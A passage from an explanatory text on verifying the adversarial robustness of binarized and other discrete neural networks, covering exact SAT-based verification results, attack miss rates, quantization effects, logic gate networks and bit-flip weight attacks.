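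On MNIST, the usual method and BinMask removed similar shares of all weights, 81% and 84%. But the usual method removed only 16% and 40% of the weights in the two convolutional layers, while BinMask removed 91% and 90%. With BinMask, the average solving time was 0.002 seconds instead of 756, and accuracy was 97.35% instead of 97.59%. These networks were not trained to resist attacks.

For the larger network, sparsity alone wasn't enough, so Jia and Rinard added the penalty on thresholds described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered the average solving time from 206 to 0.009 seconds but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 53.91% to 35.17%.

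They also trained the networks on images altered by PGD. If the attack used in training misses some errors, a network can learn to resist that attack without losing those errors, so they tried several ways of estimating the gradient. The table shows the results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm limit of 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

| Gradient used in training and attack | Unaltered images | After PGD | Exact |
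|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Hyperbolic tangent with adjustable steepness | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| The same, plus counterexamples from the verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The third method uses the derivative 1 − tanh²(αr) and chooses α before each pass through the training data to make PGD as successful as possible. It is slightly worse than the second method when judged by PGD, but more than five percentage points better when judged by exact verification. The fourth method also trains, in the last ten passes, on errors that EEV finds when PGD fails.

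Two MNIST networks trained with different threshold penalties showed a similar discrepancy. Both had an accuracy of 87.82% after PGD, so they would have looked equally robust from the attack alone, but their exact accuracies were 69.04% and 72.48%.

The next table covers the final networks. Its last column, calculated from the other three, gives the percentage of vulnerable images on which PGD found no error.

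| Dataset and limit | Network | Unaltered images | After PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 46% |
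| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

EEV could also verify a pair of networks that rejects an image when the two disagree. An attack has to make both networks choose the same wrong class. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, an attack can make the smaller network err on 33.58% of images and the larger on 22.41%, including images they already misclassify. The figure for the pair is 17.21%. Each query for the pair took an average of 0.003 seconds to solve. The pair classified 93.32% of unaltered images correctly, slightly fewer than either network alone. An attacker could still cause trouble by making the pair reject images.

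### Comparison with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with Xiao and colleagues' published results for real-valued networks of the same architecture. Those networks were also trained to be robust and easy to verify. The verification times include building the problem for the solver, which took EEV longer than solving it.

| Dataset and limit | Network | BNN, proved robust | Real-valued, proved robust | Real-valued, undecided | BNN time (s) | Real-valued time (s) |
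|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 89.29% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 0.016 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 91.68% | 95.6% | 0 | 0.11 | 157 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 66.42% | 80.68% | 1.02% | 0.015 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 77.59% | 59.6% | 24.1% | 0.12 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 26.13% | 45.93% | 1.86% | 0.027 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 30.49% | 41.4% | 9.6% | 0.18 | 366 |
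| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 18.93% | 20.27% | 2.47% | 0.033 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 22.55% | 19.8% | 5.4% | 0.18 | 422 |

Verifying the BNNs was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than verifying the real-valued networks. The real-valued network had the higher proved accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by as much as 20 percentage points, so Jia and Rinard overstate the BNNs' relative robustness when they call it comparable in most cases. In the other two comparisons, the solver ran out of time on enough images to account for the BNN's lead, and the real-valued networks would reach 83.7% and 25.2% if all the undecided images were robust. Xiao and colleagues also tested their large networks on only the first 1,000 images.

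Kim and Luedtke later tested exact solvers on networks with at most 1,100 hidden neurons, and Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues tested them on networks with at most 5,800. Jia and Rinard's network had far more, but its sparse weights and low thresholds made it much easier to verify. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor guide to what an exact verifier can handle.

### Comparing verifiers with one another

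Competitions can expose errors in verifiers even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, added a benchmark of binarized traffic-sign classifiers in 2023. If one tool reports that a network is robust and another finds a counterexample, running the network on the counterexample shows which tool is wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false claim of robustness can go unnoticed, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

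Binarized networks also make some disagreements between programs harder to resolve. With continuous inputs, rounding in the first layer can make an input a counterexample in one program's arithmetic but not in another's. A fair comparison therefore has to specify the arithmetic and the value of sign(0), or use inputs on a grid.

### Does robustness change steadily with the number of bits?

BNNs are the extreme case of quantized networks, which store numbers in a few bits, commonly four or eight. One might expect a network's robustness to rise or fall steadily as the number of bits increases, so that results for one bit would indicate what happens at four. A linear classifier with two inputs shows that this need not be true. Let its score margin be

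f = 1.6x₁ − 0.8x₂,

and let the adversary change each input by up to 0.25 from the clean input (1, 1). The worst case is x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 1.25.

| Weights rounded to | Weights | Margin on the clean input | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole numbers | 2 and −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| halves | 1.5 and −1 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| quarters | 1.5 and −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| no rounding | 1.6 and −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

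Each row from whole numbers to quarters needs one more bit per weight than the row before. The classifier is robust with whole numbers, not robust with halves, and robust again with quarters. A proof for one precision therefore doesn't carry over to a higher or lower one, even when both versions come from the same trained network.

### How the input encoding affects robustness

The number of bits used for the input can matter more than the rest of the network. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that compare each pixel with a few thresholds and look up the resulting bit patterns in memory. These networks have no ±1 weights, but as in BNNs that binarize their inputs, an input change that crosses no threshold has no effect.

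Coutinho and colleagues increased the number of thresholds per pixel from one to six without changing the rest of the classifier. This gave an attacker more thresholds to cross, while accuracy on MNIST stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. When changes to an image were limited to a Euclidean distance of 3, a search attack succeeded on 60.2% of correctly classified images with one threshold, 74.9% with two, 89.6% with four and 94.8% with six.

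With four thresholds per pixel, the search attack succeeded on nearly nine out of ten images, but random noise of the same Euclidean size lowered accuracy only from 94.80% to 93.84%. A test with random noise alone would therefore have suggested that the classifier was robust.

The same reasoning helps to explain Jia and Rinard's results on MNIST. Their rounding of pixels is so coarse that the adversary cannot raise a black pixel by even half a step, and the pixel always rounds back to black. According to Coutinho and colleagues, 81% of the pixels in the MNIST test images are exactly black, so the adversary cannot change most of the first layer's input. The rounding is a legitimate defence, and the verifier's proofs take it into account, but it depends on the black backgrounds of MNIST and would help much less with colour photographs.

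### Networks made of logic gates

The SAT methods developed for BNNs also work for logic gate networks, which have no weighted sums in their hidden layers. Each neuron in these networks is a gate with two inputs, such as AND or XOR. Training determines the type of each gate, while the connections are random and fixed. Each gate can be encoded in a few clauses, and only the output requires counting, because the predicted class is the one with the most true bits. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues translated such networks into clauses and gave them to an ordinary SAT solver.

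Kresse and colleagues used this to check properties that hold for every possible input, whereas most of the robustness queries above concern one image at a time. To check fairness, they used two copies of the network, as Baluta and colleagues did. The solver looks for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute but receive different classes, even though the network is confident about the first input. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the output bits that are true. Kresse and colleagues repeated the query with different confidence thresholds to find, to within 0.05, the lowest threshold above which no such pair exists.

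The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified records with 7 to 16 features, such as income and credit data. With a limit of eight hours per network, the solver finished the gender and ethnicity searches for all networks except those with more than 100 gates per layer on one credit dataset. Queries took longer near the threshold where the answer changed from unfair to fair, as Cheng and colleagues had suspected of their traffic-sign queries.

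These results suggest that the logical approach suits discrete networks in general. They don't show that it would work as well for large image classifiers made of gates, and Kresse and colleagues describe their work as a first step.

### Errors in the weights

All the proofs above assume that the network's weights don't change after verification. An attacker who can alter a device's memory can change the weights instead of the input. In the small network, suppose someone flips the bit that stores the weight of x₂ in the first neuron, which then computes sign(x₁ − x₂ + x₃). The clean input still has a margin of 3, so a simple test would not detect the change. But flipping x₁ now makes both hidden neurons output −1 and reduces the margin to −1, so the network is no longer robust to every single input flip, as it was before the weight changed.

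Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) tested such attacks on trained networks in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*. Their method, which needs no data, flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per convolutional filter. They applied it to a binarized version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, because researchers had often assumed that binary weights resist such tampering. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each network lost.

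| Signs flipped | Binarized ResNet-18 | Full-precision ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 70.6% |

The binarized network withstood one or two flips better but lost far more accuracy with three or more. The two versions were trained differently, so binarization may not account for the whole difference. It is also unclear how much the result concerns the binary weights themselves, because stored ±1 weights all have the same absolute value. A ranking by size has to use something else, perhaps scale factors or layers kept in full precision.

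The weakness also affects large networks that are not binarized. Galil and colleagues chose two sign flips that reduced a 30-billion-parameter language model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 78% to zero.

Verifiers can also let the adversary flip bits in the stored weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks with four to eight bits per weight and 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons. Its tool, BFAVerifier, first replaces each weight that an attacker might alter with a range of values and computes bounds on the scores. If the bounds are inconclusive, it solves an exact integer program. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, for example from 85 to −43, while a flip in a BNN always changes a weight by 2. The same approach could therefore suit BNNs, but each weight that may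 flip adds another variable to the integer program.

### How good a proxy are BNNs for other networks?

The best reason to study BNNs is that they provide reliable answers for thousands of images, so developers can look at the individual cases where a new attack or bound failed. Mistakes like the reversed ranking of training methods on CIFAR-10 are hard to detect any other way.

The measured failure rates transfer less well. Jia and Rinard's comparison lets readers calculate how many vulnerable images PGD missed on the small real-valued networks, as a range because some images were undecided.

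| Dataset and limit | BNN | Real-valued network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 51% | 17–18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 51% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30% | 23–32% |

The BNN figures would have made the attack look weaker than it was on real-valued networks in the first and third rows, and stronger in the second. The two teams may also have used different attack settings. Gradient attacks can miss many errors in both kinds of network, but the miss rate for one kind doesn't predict the rate for the other.

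The same caution applies to verifiers. A bound for the sign activation relies on it having only two possible outputs, unlike ReLU, so a relaxation that is tight for BNNs may be loose for other networks. The fastest results also come from networks trained to suit the solver, and their robustness and errors may differ from those of networks trained only for accuracy. The CIFAR-10 versions classified fewer than half of the unaltered test images correctly.

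BNNs are better for finding faults in a method than for predicting its performance on other networks. If a verifier reports that a BNN is robust and an exact solver finds a counterexample, the verifier has a fault that could affect any network. An attack that finds every error in a set of BNNs may still fail on a larger network with continuous activations.
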